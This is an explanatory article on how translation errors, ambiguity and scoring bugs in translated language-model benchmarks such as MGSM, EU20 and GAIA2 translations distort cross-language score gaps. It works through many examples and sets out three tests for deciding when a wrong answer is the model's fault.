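# Translation ambiguity in multilingual evaluation of language models: telling model errors from translation errors

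## Translated tests and what a score gap is taken to show

Developers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most widely used benchmarks were first written in English. To learn how well a model works in another language, such as Swahili or Polish, researchers usually translate an English benchmark and test the model on both versions. The score gap is the English score minus the score on the translated version. People commonly take a large gap to mean that the model is weaker in the second language.

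That interpretation is sometimes wrong, because translating a question can change it. A translation error makes the question say something different from the original. Translation ambiguity lets the question be read in a way that makes the official answer wrong, when the original ruled out that reading or made it less likely. In both cases, a model can understand the translated question correctly and still be marked wrong. The best models now score above 90% on several translated tests, so a few bad questions can account for much of the score gap between two languages.

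### The parts of an item

An item is one test question with its answer key, the answer that counts as correct. The model receives the question in a prompt, which may also include instructions on how to format the reply and a few solved examples. A scorer, which may be a simple rule, a program or another language model, then compares the reply with the key. The original version of an item, usually in English, is called the source, and the translation is called the target.

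In a sample problem from *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022), the paper that introduced the mathematics test MGSM, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The model has to work out how many he has now, and the correct answer is 11. Models usually write out their working rather than reply with only a number, so the scorer has to find the answer in the reply. The public script that Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) initially used for MGSM in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* searches the reply for a fixed word ("Answer" in English, a counterpart in each other language) and takes the last number after it. Changing the language therefore affects the scoring as well as the question, because the keyword also needs a translation and a rule that works for English numbers may not work for French ones.

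The answer key for a multiple-choice item gives only the position of the correct option. The translated item keeps the same key, but the key is still correct only if the translated options differ from one another in the same way as the originals.

### Four ways to make another version

MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) consists of 250 problems from GSM8K, an English collection of school mathematics problems, professionally translated into ten languages: Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. All the translators were native speakers with at least two years of experience, and all signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation. The vendor also checked the texts for overlap with the output of popular translation programs. These are respectable precautions, but six of the ten languages had a single translator, and the vendor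 sent only a random subset of the texts to an additional translator for checking.

Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, used the commercial service DeepL to translate five English tests into 20 European languages, arguing that a custom benchmark for each language would take too much time and money. The resulting EU20 suite contains GSM8K, the science questions of ARC, the text continuations of HellaSwag, the truthfulness questions of TruthfulQA, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. The MMLU part alone has 280,840 translated items. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, a later audit of the suite, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) acknowledged that checking the quality of the translated items was not the main aim of the first release.

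*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), a 42-language version of MMLU, relies partly on post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine translation. The team ran the whole exam through Google Translate, then paid professionals to edit four languages and recruited volunteers for eleven more. A language needed only 50 human-translated samples to enter the volunteer group. For ten other languages the team used MMMLU, a professional translation of MMLU that OpenAI had released in 14 languages, and they left the machine translations for another sixteen unedited. The editors made 7,565 changes, affecting 36.9% of the samples they reviewed. Professionals changed 38.5% and volunteers 17.7%, a difference that Singh and colleagues attribute to time and resources rather than to the quality of the translations. *Building a European Multilingual Evaluation Dataset* (2026) describes a project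 in which the Directorate-General for Translation and master's students of translation adapt MMLU to 11 European languages.

The fourth way is to write new items in each language from local material. INCLUDE, one of the tests that *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) surveys, does this for 44 languages. These items avoid translation errors, but they have no English counterparts, so they can't be used to measure a score gap.

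Many suites mix these methods. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) includes a European version of IFEval, a test of instruction-following. Ten of its languages come from native speakers or professional translators, ten are listed as localised and verified, and thirty come from machine translation with some localisation. Danish is in the first group and Icelandic in the third, so comparing a model's scores in those two languages also compares two ways of translating.

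Two further tests concern agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. GAIA consists of questions that require searching and tool use to answer. GAIA2 places the agent in a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. Human annotators wrote its 800 scenarios, according to *ARE* (2025), and the answer key for each is a set of actions the agent should have taken. The scorer combines fixed rules with a judging model. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that the scorer's agreement with human labels on 450 runs was 0.98, against 0.72 for a judging model alone. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, machine-translated four of the seven parts of GAIA2 into ten languages. The translation has to be consistent across the task and all the apps. If the task names an event one way and the translated calendar names it another, the agent may be unable to complete the task.

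### Why every language gets the same items

If a model does worse on problems written in Swahili than on different problems written in English, the Swahili problems might be harder. Testing the model on the same problems in translation rules out that explanation, as long as translation doesn't change their difficulty. Thellmann and colleagues think translated tests are worth auditing and repairing because Europe's native test suites differ in scope, method and choice of tasks.

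A drawback of translating MMLU is that the test remains largely American in every language. Annotators working with Singh and colleagues reviewed 2,850 MMLU questions and marked 28% as needing cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. Of the questions that needed geographic knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Even a flawless translation of a question about US law is a questionable measure of a model's ability in Telugu.

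Developers publish scores from these tests as a routine part of describing their products. Late in 2026 Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for software developers, gave Global-MMLU results for four Claude models in 14 languages besides English. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score. Four of the languages are enough to show the pattern:

| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
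|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 96.3% | 93.6% | 87.0% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| Spanish | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

Relative figures have to be converted to percentage points to give a score gap. If the English accuracy of Fable 5.2 is above 90%, its Yoruba figure means a gap of roughly 1.4 or 1.5 percentage points. Anthropic also left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that went unanswered, up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score. Though small, this share is larger than any shortfall in the Fable 5.2 column, and if the omitted questions differ between languages, the two scores are not based on quite the same questions.

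The 14 languages are exactly those for which Global-MMLU has professional translation or paid post-editing. The average of 94.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers all 42 languages, including the raw machine translations.

### From a score gap to a weakness

Getting from such a number to a statement about the model takes four premises, which authors seldom write out:

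1. The target question means the same as the source question.
2. The answer key is right for the target question.
3. The scorer treats replies in both languages alike.
4. The model has not seen one version more than the other during training.
5. Therefore the score gap measures the model's weakness in the target language.

Peter and colleagues deliberately followed this reasoning, as a research group might in good faith. On the original MGSM, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French. The usual inference would be that GPT-5 is far worse at French than at Swahili, which is hard to believe because it had so much more French to learn from. Other models also scored lower in French, and patterns like this led the team to re-examine the test. Most of the gap disappeared after they corrected the items and the scorer.

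A confound is a factor that changes along with the one under study and also affects the result, so the result alone cannot show which was responsible. Here, the factor under study is the model's ability in a language, so anything else that changes with the language and affects the score is a confound.

EU20 provides a good case. Thellmann and colleagues set the scores of Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, beside each language's share of Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies much of the training text for many models. English makes up 45% of the archive, and the model averaged 0.79 on it. Estonian and Latvian make up little more than 0.1% each, and it averaged 0.66 on both. Swedish and Danish did better than their share would suggest, perhaps, the team thought, because they profit from English and other Germanic text. Yet when the 2026 audit ran an automatic quality estimator over the translations,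 German, Danish and Swedish came out on top, with Estonian and Latvian near the bottom. So the amount of training text, kinship with English and the quality of the translation overlap heavily, and the scores cannot separate them. (The estimator is itself a language model of sorts and may be less reliable in small languages, which muddies things further.)

Each premise, if false, introduces its own confound. If the translated question differs in meaning from the original, the score partly measures the quality of the translation. For example, the German version of one MGSM item omitted a "not" and asked how many girls were in the scouts instead of how many were not, so a model that understood the German perfectly would be marked wrong.

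The answer key can be wrong even when the question is translated correctly, for instance when someone adapts an item to local currency or units but keeps the old answer. A key that is wrong in both languages distorts the comparison less, because it lowers both scores, unless the model has memorised the official English answer.

A faulty scorer can mark a correct answer wrong because of how a language punctuates numbers. For example, the public MGSM script reads the French reply "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. Caciolai and colleagues found a related defect in the GAIA2 judge, which could reject a faithful action in another language because one of its prompts contained only English examples.

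Uneven exposure to test problems in training can also widen the gap, by raising the English score. Researchers suspect that models were trained on GSM8K's English problems, and Peter and colleagues note that if the translations have leaked less, the gap is artificially wide. This can happen even when neither the translation nor the model's Swahili is at fault.

The list also rests on the assumption that test conditions are the same across languages, which was not quite true in EU20. In English, the solved examples that precede an ARC question came from the same difficulty level as the question, but in the translated versions they came from a mixture of easy and hard items.

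One argument for translated tests is that they rank models much as people do. Thellmann and colleagues compared the EU20 accuracy of 17 models with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two anonymous replies. The correlation ranged from 0.57 in Czech to 0.90 in Polish, and was 0.72 in English. This is decent evidence that the Polish tests can rank models in Polish. It is not evidence about the gap between Polish and English scores, because subtracting five points from every model's Polish score would not change the correlation.

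### What five faulty items cost

How much a few faults matter depends on how good the model is. Suppose that *f* of a test's *N* items are so faulty in the target version that the model always fails them, and that it would solve a sound version of each with probability *p*. The faults then lower its score, on average, by

*f* × *p* / *N*.

With five faulty items among MGSM's 250, the loss cannot exceed 5/250, or 2 points. In 2022 Google's model PaLM solved 62.4% of MGSM in English and 55.6% with the questions in Russian, a gap of 6.8 points, or 17 items. Five faulty Russian items would have cost it about 1.1 points. Repairing them would have left most of the gap standing, and nobody's conclusions would have changed. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 95.2% in Russian, a gap of 2.4 points, or six items. The same five faults would cost it nearly the full 2 points and could account for five of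 the six. (Five is an assumed number here, not a count of the real faults in the Russian version.)

The Yoruba results for Claude allow a similar estimate. On the roughly 14,000 questions of MMLU, a gap of 1.5 points is about 210 questions, few enough that translation errors could explain all of it. Most of Haiku 5.5's 13% shortfall, however, must come from the model. Haiku worked from nearly the same Yoruba questions as Fable 5.2, and if the translation had made more than a small share of them unanswerable, Fable 5.2 would have failed those too. Weak Yoruba may not account for all of the model's part in the shortfall, since a stronger model can sometimes work out what a garbled question was supposed to mean.

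## How a translation becomes ambiguous or wrong

A translated item can be faulty before anyone translates it. If the English question already has two defensible answers (source ambiguity), a faithful translation will have the same two, and the key will match only one of them. Other faults come from the translator or from the grammar of the target language. Most published examples fall into five cases, which differ in the answers that a careful reader could defend in each version:

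| Case | Answers the English supports | Answers the translation supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity carried over | The key and another | The same two |
| Ambiguity settled wrongly | The key and another | Only the other |
| Ambiguity created | Only the key | The key and another |
| Condition dropped or altered | Only the key | A different one, because a condition is missing or has changed |
| Plain mistranslation | Only the key | A different one or none, because a word or phrase has the wrong meaning |

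The boundaries between these categories are a matter of degree, because few sentences have exactly one possible reading, and the English wording often just makes one reading much more likely. A changed condition is also a kind of mistranslation, but it has its own row because the result is usually a fluent, sensible question with a different answer, so someone who reads only the translation has no reason to suspect an error.

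### Faults that leave the answer alone

Plenty of translated items read badly without being unfair. What matters for the score is whether the correct answer has changed.

Translationese, wording that readers can understand but that bears marks of the source language, normally doesn't change the answer, and neither do some outright errors. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) collects faulty items from EU20, the suite that DeepL translated. One is an Estonian problem about a department store that hires 60 people to play Santa's elves. The Estonian word used for "elves" means ghosts or goblins, but the answer is the same because the number of people is still 60.

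Cultural misfit, where a question suits another country better than the reader's own, is a separate problem. The German MGSM problems keep their dollars and miles, which a German pupil may find odd, but the arithmetic is unchanged. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) replaces currencies, units and cultural references in its own 15-language mathematics test. It treats two versions of a problem as equivalent if the reasoning and operations match, even if the wording differs.

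Adapting units to local usage can introduce an error into an item whose only flaw was unfamiliar units. In a Danish GSM8K item, a boy who lived 2 miles from school now lives 3 km away, so the number has changed as well as the unit. A Romanian item replaces pounds of nuts with kilograms. Thellmann and colleagues say this invalidates the calculation, but they also describe the substitution as consistent throughout the item. If so, the arithmetic is unchanged and the item is fair.

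Misfit can also change the correct answer even when the translator makes no mistake. Enevoldsen and colleagues chose mathematics partly because recommended drugs, and so the right medical answers, differ between regions. If a question asks for the best drug for an illness without naming a country, the right answer may be different for an American doctor and for a reader of the translation. Such a question belongs in the table above, because the answer key is wrong under a reasonable reading.

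Errors classed as fluency errors may also change how a reader answers a test question. An analysis in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two translated tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe. Mistranslation was the most frequent accuracy error in both tests. The main fluency error was inconsistency, largely because the translations gave the same character's name in different forms. In a story about who knows what, a reader who takes two spellings for two people may well reach a different answer.

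### Ambiguities already in the English

When Peter and colleagues re-examined MGSM, they reworded 22 of the 250 English questions, or 8.8%. One was about a lemon tree that costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to look after, and grows 7 lemons a year that sell for $1.50 each. It asked how many years it would take before the owner starts earning money. He gains 7 × 1.50 − 3 = $7.50 a year, so he breaks even after exactly 12 years and first makes a profit in the 13th. The team discussed the question at length with native English speakers, who agreed that both 12 and 13 were defensible answers. They changed the question to ask in which year he starts making an overall profit.

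In another problem, a man sews a quilt with one block for each vacation. He has taken four vacations a year since he was 23 and is now 34. Subtracting the ages gives 11 years and 44 blocks. Counting both the first and the last year gives 12 years and 48 blocks. Apart from one broken question, this was the one that most models got wrong.

Some ambiguities lie in ordinary English phrases. "Two times more shells" than 25 could be 50 or 75. A phone "two times older" than a one-year-old phone could be 2 or 3 years old, so a third phone four times as old as the second could be 8 or 12. A $100 loan at 2% monthly interest grows to $106 in three months with simple interest and $106.12 with compound interest. Another question asks, as a percentage, how much more likely one die result is than another when their probabilities are 50% and 25%. The answer key gives 25, the difference between them. Peter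 and colleagues give 100 as the other defensible answer, because the first result is twice as likely. Enevoldsen and colleagues found nearly the same question in their source material and gave the other answer as 200.

The 8.8% figure is an imprecise measure of ambiguity, because some of the edits were for general clarity and the team could have overlooked ambiguous questions on which the models' answers matched the answer key. Models probably match the key on ambiguous questions often. GPT-5 missed only six of the original English items, so it must have given the official answer to at least 16 of the 22 that the team later reworded, either by correctly guessing the question writer's intention or by recalling the answer from memory.

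A carried-over ambiguity, like a key that is wrong in both languages, distorts the score gap less than the other cases do, unless one reading is more tempting in one language than in the other. In another MGSM problem, two people catch starfish, sea horses and clownfish, and the question is how many fish they caught. The key gives 32, which includes the starfish; without them the total would be 17. A starfish is not a fish, but its English name makes it easy to count as one. The usual German name, *Seestern*, and the French *étoile de mer* both mean "sea star", so readers of those languages have less reason to count it, even if the translation is correct.

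A source problem can also contain an error rather than an ambiguity. In one MGSM problem, Adrien's salary was 30% higher than Lylah's, but the answer key, $95,200, is correct only if Lylah's was 30% lower than Adrien's. The correct answer to the problem as written is about $99,077. Even a perfect translation preserves this mismatch, so the answer key is wrong in every language.

### When the translator has to choose

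A translator often can't preserve an ambiguity, because the target language has separate words for the two meanings. The translator then has to pick one.

One search task in OmnilingualGAIA2 involves calendar events whose titles begin with "Research". In English, "title" can mean the name of an event or a person's position, and the sentence structure here shows that it means the event's name. The machine translation used words for job titles, such as *cargos* in Spanish. Caciolai and colleagues report that the agent, Claude Opus 4.7, ran the task three times per language. It passed every run in English and failed every run in Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese, because it filtered by job title and found nothing. The Indonesian version had the same error, using *gelar* (a title that a person holds) instead of *judul* (the title of a text or event), but the agent worked out what the user meant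 and passed every run.

The answer options in MMLU's questions about moral scenarios combine "wrong" and "not wrong". In English, "wrong" can mean immoral or incorrect. The French version in EU20 uses *faux*, which means incorrect or false, so a moral judgement becomes a factual one. In the Slovenian version of one of these questions, two different options, "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong", were both translated as *Ni napačno, ni napačno*. If either is the correct answer, even a model that understands the question can only guess between them.

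The German version of an MGSM problem about buying glasses is harder to classify. A glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and the customer wants 16. Half the glasses therefore cost $5 and half cost $3, which gives the key:

8 × 5 + 8 × 3 = 64.

The German has *jedes weitere Glas*, "each additional glass". Now only the first glass is at full price, and the total is

5 + 15 × 3 = 50.

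Peter and colleagues treat this as a translation error, and a model that answers 50 has answered the German version correctly. The translator may have taken the English as a loose description of the kind of offer shops make, with a discount on every item after the first. This is a wrongly resolved ambiguity if the English allows that reading and a plain mistranslation if it doesn't, but the item needs the same correction either way.

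### Distinctions that the target language does not mark

English nouns and pronouns carry information that some other languages leave to context. When a question depends on that information, a correct translation can be more ambiguous than the original.

In another OmnilingualGAIA2 task, the user says "Delete my contact from the US". The singular implies that there is only one such contact, but the address book has two. The agent is supposed to ask which one the user means before deleting anything, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in all three English runs. Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian have no articles and do not require a plural form, so the translation of "my contact" can just as well mean several contacts. In those languages the agent detected no conflict and deleted both contacts in every run. Spanish keeps the singular, and the agent passed two of the three Spanish runs. It failed the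 third for an unrelated reason, because it found only one of the contacts.

This is the clearest published example of translation ambiguity in the strict sense, because no word in the translation is wrong. A translator could have added a word meaning "one", but only after realising that the task depended on the number. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one task, one model and three runs per language. The agent may also have been more careless in those languages for other reasons. Whether it should have checked before deleting anything is a separate question about blame.

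Pronouns that don't mark gender can also make a translation ambiguous. In one MGSM problem, Steve eats twice as many tomatoes as his girlfriend, "he" eats 6 a day, and each vine produces 3 a week. The English "he" must refer to Steve, who needs 42 tomatoes a week, or 14 vines. (Peter and colleagues flag a different ambiguity in this problem, which is whether Steve is also growing tomatoes for his girlfriend.) Bengali, one of the MGSM languages, uses the same pronouns for men and women. If a Bengali translation uses a pronoun for "he", it could mean that the girlfriend eats 6, in which case Steve eats 12 and needs 28 vines. Repeating Steve's name would prevent this, if the translator noticed the problem.

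The reverse happens when the target language requires a distinction that English leaves out. A medical question in MMLU describes a 14-year-old boy who has grown breasts, and then refers to "this patient". French has to mark the patient as male or female, and the EU20 translation uses the feminine *cette patiente*. Breast growth in a boy calls for a diagnosis, but in a 14-year-old girl it is normal puberty. This was an ordinary mistranslation, since the English had already made the patient's sex clear, but it was possible only because French marks gender where the English phrase does not.

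### Conditions lost or altered

A third agent task concerns the cities that the user "booked a cab to" this month. The word "to" excludes cities where a cab only picked the user up. The Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian translations omitted it, although all three languages can express a destination. The agent included a pickup city and failed all three runs in each language. The Spanish translation kept a preposition but attached it to *reservar* ("to reserve"), which does not express movement. The result looks faithful but is unclear, and the agent passed one run in three. The faults in the translations are clear from the text, but their effect on the score is uncertain because two of the English runs crashed, leaving a single pass for comparison.

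Three of the German errors in MGSM are of this kind:

- A flower seller who rounds his prices to the nearest dollar in English rounds them up in German. The two rules agree for a price of $2.74 but not for $2.12, which becomes $2 in English and $3 in German. Whether the final answer changes depends on the prices in the problem.
- An orange that costs "5 less" than a watermelon costs "5 times less" in German. If the watermelon were $45, the orange would be $40 in English and $9 in German.
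- The question about how many girls are not in the scouts lost its "not", as mentioned earlier. The German question has the same answer as the English one only if exactly half the girls are scouts.

Machine translation produces similar faults. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested twelve models on mGSM-Symbolic, a machine-translated set of school mathematics problems. One problem asks what percentage of a group of 900 animals have spots. Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", 702 puppies in all, and another 99 animals in the group are spotted, so the answer is 801/900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese versions mention the 13 puppies but leave out their spots. The best answer to that text is 99/900, or 11%, which is the answer in the Bengali transcripts. All twelve models, including three commercial systems that were right more than two thirds of the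 time over the whole test, scored zero in both languages on this problem and on a second version with different numbers.

In the Chinese translation of another problem, every apartment in five complexes is vacant, instead of eight in each, which changes the correct answer from 40 to 500. Two Thai items omit the words "than the other N combined", where N is a number, from a comparison. This makes it unclear what the quantity is larger than, so the items may have no correct answer.

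Plain mistranslations can be just as damaging, but they are often easier to spot because the text stops making sense. A French history question in EU20 changes the period 600–1450 C.E. to B.C.E., which puts the dates in reverse order. A less obvious error in a Danish science question replaces a shorter stopping distance with a shorter stopping time. Models can sometimes infer the intended meaning. One German MGSM problem has Thursday where the English has Tuesday, which strictly speaking makes the question invalid. Most models still gave the right answer, and Peter and colleagues found the error only by reading the item.

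### Why professional translators write faulty items

Professional translators wrote all the German examples above, and their procedure helps to explain how the faults were missed. *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* describes the translators' native language, their experience and the ban on machine translation, but doesn't mention anyone solving the translated problems or comparing the answers with the key. German was one of only four languages with more than one translator, so a shortage of people is not an obvious explanation. The vendor's two checks would not have caught many of these faults. One looked for overlap with machine translation programs, which can reveal cheating but not errors in the question. The other used a second translator, who saw only a random subset.

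A person can translate a word problem well without solving it. *Jedes weitere Glas* is good German, but anyone who solved the problem in German would get 50 and see that this didn't match the answer key. Solving the problems would also have exposed the lost "not" and the "5 times less". The evidence that the translators didn't do this is circumstantial, since none of these studies compared translators who solved the problems with translators who didn't. Still, this explanation fits the errors better than incompetence does, because the mistakes are in small words like "not" and "second", which hardly affect how a sentence reads but can change the answer.

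Translators would not catch every problem by solving the items. A translator who has just read "my contact" in English knows that it means one person, and will probably read the Mandarin version that way too. Someone who has never seen the original is more likely to notice the second meaning. Solving the quilt item would not reveal its ambiguity either, because a translator could count either 11 or 12 years and think the question has only one answer.

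Lack of context is another cause. The options of a multiple-choice item depend on the question for their grammar and often for their meaning, so a translator who sees them without the question has to guess at both. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) traces systematic errors in existing translations of MMLU and HellaSwag to translating questions and options separately. In one HellaSwag example, the translated endings no longer follow properly from the start of the story. The one-word option "Wrong" is similarly hard to translate without its question.

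Difficult subject matter makes ambiguity and error more likely. *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 500 mathematics problems in 18 languages, ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. The researchers note that translators need to know both the language and the mathematics, and that such people are rare. One wrong term can make a problem useless. GPT-4o therefore drafted the translations, mathematicians listed the terms in each problem that had to be right, and language experts with basic mathematics used the lists to correct the drafts. At the hardest level, the experts found content errors in 0.8% of the French drafts and 20% of the Swahili and Thai ones. The easiest problems mostly used existing translations, including MGSM's in ten languages, so any errors in those could have carried over into PolyMath.

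Enevoldsen and colleagues worked differently from the MGSM team in almost every respect. Their translators were native speakers with technical training, who all used a language model for help. The team corrected the English problems first, so that ambiguities would not carry over into 14 other languages. After translation, they generated 20 versions of each problem and had Claude Opus 4.8 solve them. Whenever it got a problem wrong, they read its reasoning, and native speakers corrected any faults in the translation. This is close to having someone solve every translated item with the answer key at hand. It should expose a lost "not" or a wrong multiplier, but it can miss a fault if a strong model still reaches the expected answer, as most models did despite the Thursday fault in the German translation.

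## When a wrong answer is the model's fault

A fault in an item doesn't excuse every model that fails it. One model may answer correctly in spite of the fault, and another might have failed a perfect translation too. Blaming a model for a wrong answer therefore requires a definition of model error. Researchers rely on three tests, mostly without naming them:

- Reader test: the failure is the model's if a competent native reader who saw only the translation would have given the correct answer.
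- Repair test: the failure is the model's if the model still fails once someone has repaired the translation. If it now succeeds, the translation was at fault.
- Source test: the failure is the model's, and shows a weakness in the target language, if the same model answers the source correctly.

The tests can give different verdicts on the same answer. In the German MGSM item about glasses, the translation changed the correct total from $64 to $50. Suppose a model answers 64 in English and 50 in German. The model is not at fault by the reader test, because a German reader would also say 50, or by the repair test, because the model would presumably say 64 once the translation was fixed. By the source test, however, the model is at fault for being bad at German.

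### Asking native readers

The reader test is closest to the everyday idea of fault, since it holds the model to a standard that people meet. It needs human scores in the target language, which translated benchmarks seldom provide. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) collected such scores for a comprehension test they adapted from English into 11 languages. In one item, test-takers read "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and answer whether Mary deceived Lucy. Forty native speakers took the test in each language, and three models took it 40 times in each.

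People scored between 94% and 98% in every language. In Japanese they scored 98%, while GPT-4o and Grok-3 scored 59% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 51%. The same models scored between 75% and 91% in English, so someone who saw only the models' scores might well suspect the Japanese translation. The Japanese readers' results make that very unlikely. (These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores say little about current ones.)

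Readers can still average 98% on a 50-item test when one item is unanswerable in Japanese, so the reader test needs people's results on each item. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, is a promising source, because pupils answer the same questions in their own languages after an unusually careful translation process. In *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 25 of PISA's multiple-choice questions in 43 official translations. With high reasoning effort, Claude scored 100% in seven languages but only 88% in Greek, its lowest result. Greek also tied for GPT-5.1's lowest. Claude's 12-point shortfall in Greek amounts to three questions, and Greek pupils' answers to those questions would show whether the Greek text is hard for everyone. But Sapenov and Savelka compare the models with pupils only in general terms.

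It is also hard to say who counts as a competent reader. To answer a question on American contract law, a native reader of Telugu has to know the law as well as the language. Otherwise the reader will get it wrong too, and under this test no model would be at fault for a wrong answer.

Even competent readers sometimes disagree. For *XCOPA* (2020), a test of everyday cause and effect in 11 languages, the translators also chose the answers. About 2% of their choices differed from the majority's, partly because of ambiguous English and partly because of the translators' different cultural assumptions. The translators had also read the English, so their answers don't quite show how people who read only the translation would respond.

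### Repairing the item or going back to the source

The repair test needs no panel of readers, and it examines the same item that the model failed. However, a new translation may be easier than the old one even if the old one was sound. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 25 models answered the same items in English, in the benchmark's human translation, and in a new translation by a language model. The items came from Belebele, a reading test, and XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

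The models scored higher on the language model's translations than on the human ones in all 23 test-language pairs, though only 12 of the differences were statistically significant. Average accuracy rose from 94.1% to 97.7% on Belebele and from 81.2% to 87.1% on XNLI. One explanation suggested in the paper is that the language model's translations stay close to the English, which makes them easier for models. Some of the human translations may also have been faulty. If a model fails on the human translation and passes on the language model's, the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

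Sapenov and Savelka saw a much smaller rise, of about half a point, when they replaced PISA's official translations with Google Translate's. That rise is weak evidence that the official translations were faulty. Correcting only the faulty words in an item gives better evidence of a translation error than retranslating the whole item. The uncorrected item also needs another run, because a model may answer it correctly on a second attempt.

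The source test applies the reasoning behind the score gap to a single item. A correct answer in English shows that the model has the knowledge the question needs, unless it has memorised the answer. It doesn't show whether a wrong answer in German comes from the model's poor German or from a poor translation.

Failing a task in English also doesn't prove that a model would fail a sound translation of it. Caciolai and colleagues paired each English agent task with each of its translations. In 1,048 of these pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 never passed the English version, but in 320 of those it passed the translation at least once. Luck explains some of this, since each version was run at most three times.

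The source test gives the right result when the model itself mistranslates the question. Many models that reason at length do so in English, whatever language the question is in. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) looked at the wrong answers that one such model, QwQ-32B, gave on MGSM, and used GPT-4o mini to identify those caused by mistranslating the question. Mistranslation accounted for 30% of the wrong answers in languages with plenty of digital text and 77% in languages with little. If the item itself is sound, a model that mistranslates it into English is at fault.

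### When the answer key or the scorer is wrong

All three tests rely on correct answers being marked correct. An error in the answer key or the scorer can make a correct answer count as wrong, even when the question is translated well.

*GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) corrects a machine-translated version of GAIA, a test of searching and tool use. One question asks for a country's three-letter Olympic code. The answer is CUB, for Cuba, but the translation program translated the code as the English noun "cub", so the Arabic answer key became the word for a lion cub. An agent or Arabic speaker who answered correctly would be marked wrong.

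Leaving the key in English can be just as bad. German chess players write *Td5* for a rook's move to d5, because a rook is a *Turm* in German. If the key keeps the English *Rd5*, the scorer marks the German answer wrong, because it ignores only differences in spacing, capitals and punctuation. Other keys, such as the country code, should stay untranslated, so someone has to decide item by item.

In MGSM, the problem is more often in how the scoring script parses the replies. The public script deletes commas and treats a dot as a decimal point, so it parses "2.000" as 2 and the French price "64,00" as 6400. It also parses "2 000", with a space, as 000. The French prompt asks for *la réponse entière*, which can mean "the integer answer" or "the whole answer", so a model that writes out the cents has arguably followed the instruction, even though "64,00" isn't written as an integer.

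Bengali has its own digits, in which 11 is ১১. Peter and colleagues found that Bengali was the only MGSM language in which models often replied in native digits, and the public scoring script didn't match these with the digits in the key. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 98.4% in English and 45.2% in Bengali. It scored 86.4% on the same Bengali questions with a new scorer that converted the digits. The old scorer had rejected at least 103 correct answers out of 250, which accounted for more than three quarters of the gap between English and Bengali.

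The repair test would have missed this. When the team corrected the questions but kept the old scorer, Gemma scored 44.0%, so almost all of its failures would have looked like model errors.

Longer written replies have to be scored by a person or a judging model, and judging models make less predictable mistakes. Linguists working with Caciolai and colleagues found several. In one task, the judge failed two Japanese runs for leaving out a currency unit but passed another that also left it out. In a different task, it rejected a Spanish message for the misspelling "Dupon", although the agent had written "Dupont". Fixed rules can also be unfair. Some agents working in Japanese and Indonesian left something out, corrected the mistake and ended with the right result, but still failed because the scorer compares the number of actions with the key. The team's scheme attributes these failures to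 the agent, although the team describes them as largely a measurement problem.

Doğruöz, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, surveyed 33 papers that used judging models in this way. They report that the models' verdicts were inconsistent, and that researchers trusted them too much and often used only one judge. A second judge would probably have caught the "Dupon" error.

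### Cases on which the tests disagree

The table shows what is at fault under each test. It assumes the model answers the English version correctly, except in the last row, where it answers that version incorrectly too.

| Case | Reader test | Repair test | Source test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent translation with a different answer (the German glasses) | Not the model | Not the model | The model |
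| Sound question, wrong key (the lion cub) | Not the model | The model | The model |
| Awkward wording that people understand | The model | Not the model | The model |
| Faulty item that the model would have failed anyway | Not the model | The model | Not a weakness in the language |

Models sometimes get a faulty item right, as most did with the German problem in which "Tuesday" had become "Thursday". If a model fails that problem, the fault is hard to assign. A German reader might well notice the slip and work out the intended day, which would make the failure the model's under the reader test. Under the repair test, it is the translator's. Both tests are partly right, because the translator made the item harder but most models still solved it.

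A pass shows that the task was possible, but it doesn't show that the translation is good. Caciolai and colleagues treat any task that the agent passed at least once in a language as "translation-clean by construction". But in their own example of the mistranslated "title", the agent passed in Indonesian despite the wrong word. They also attribute 12% of the failures on tasks with mixed results to translation.

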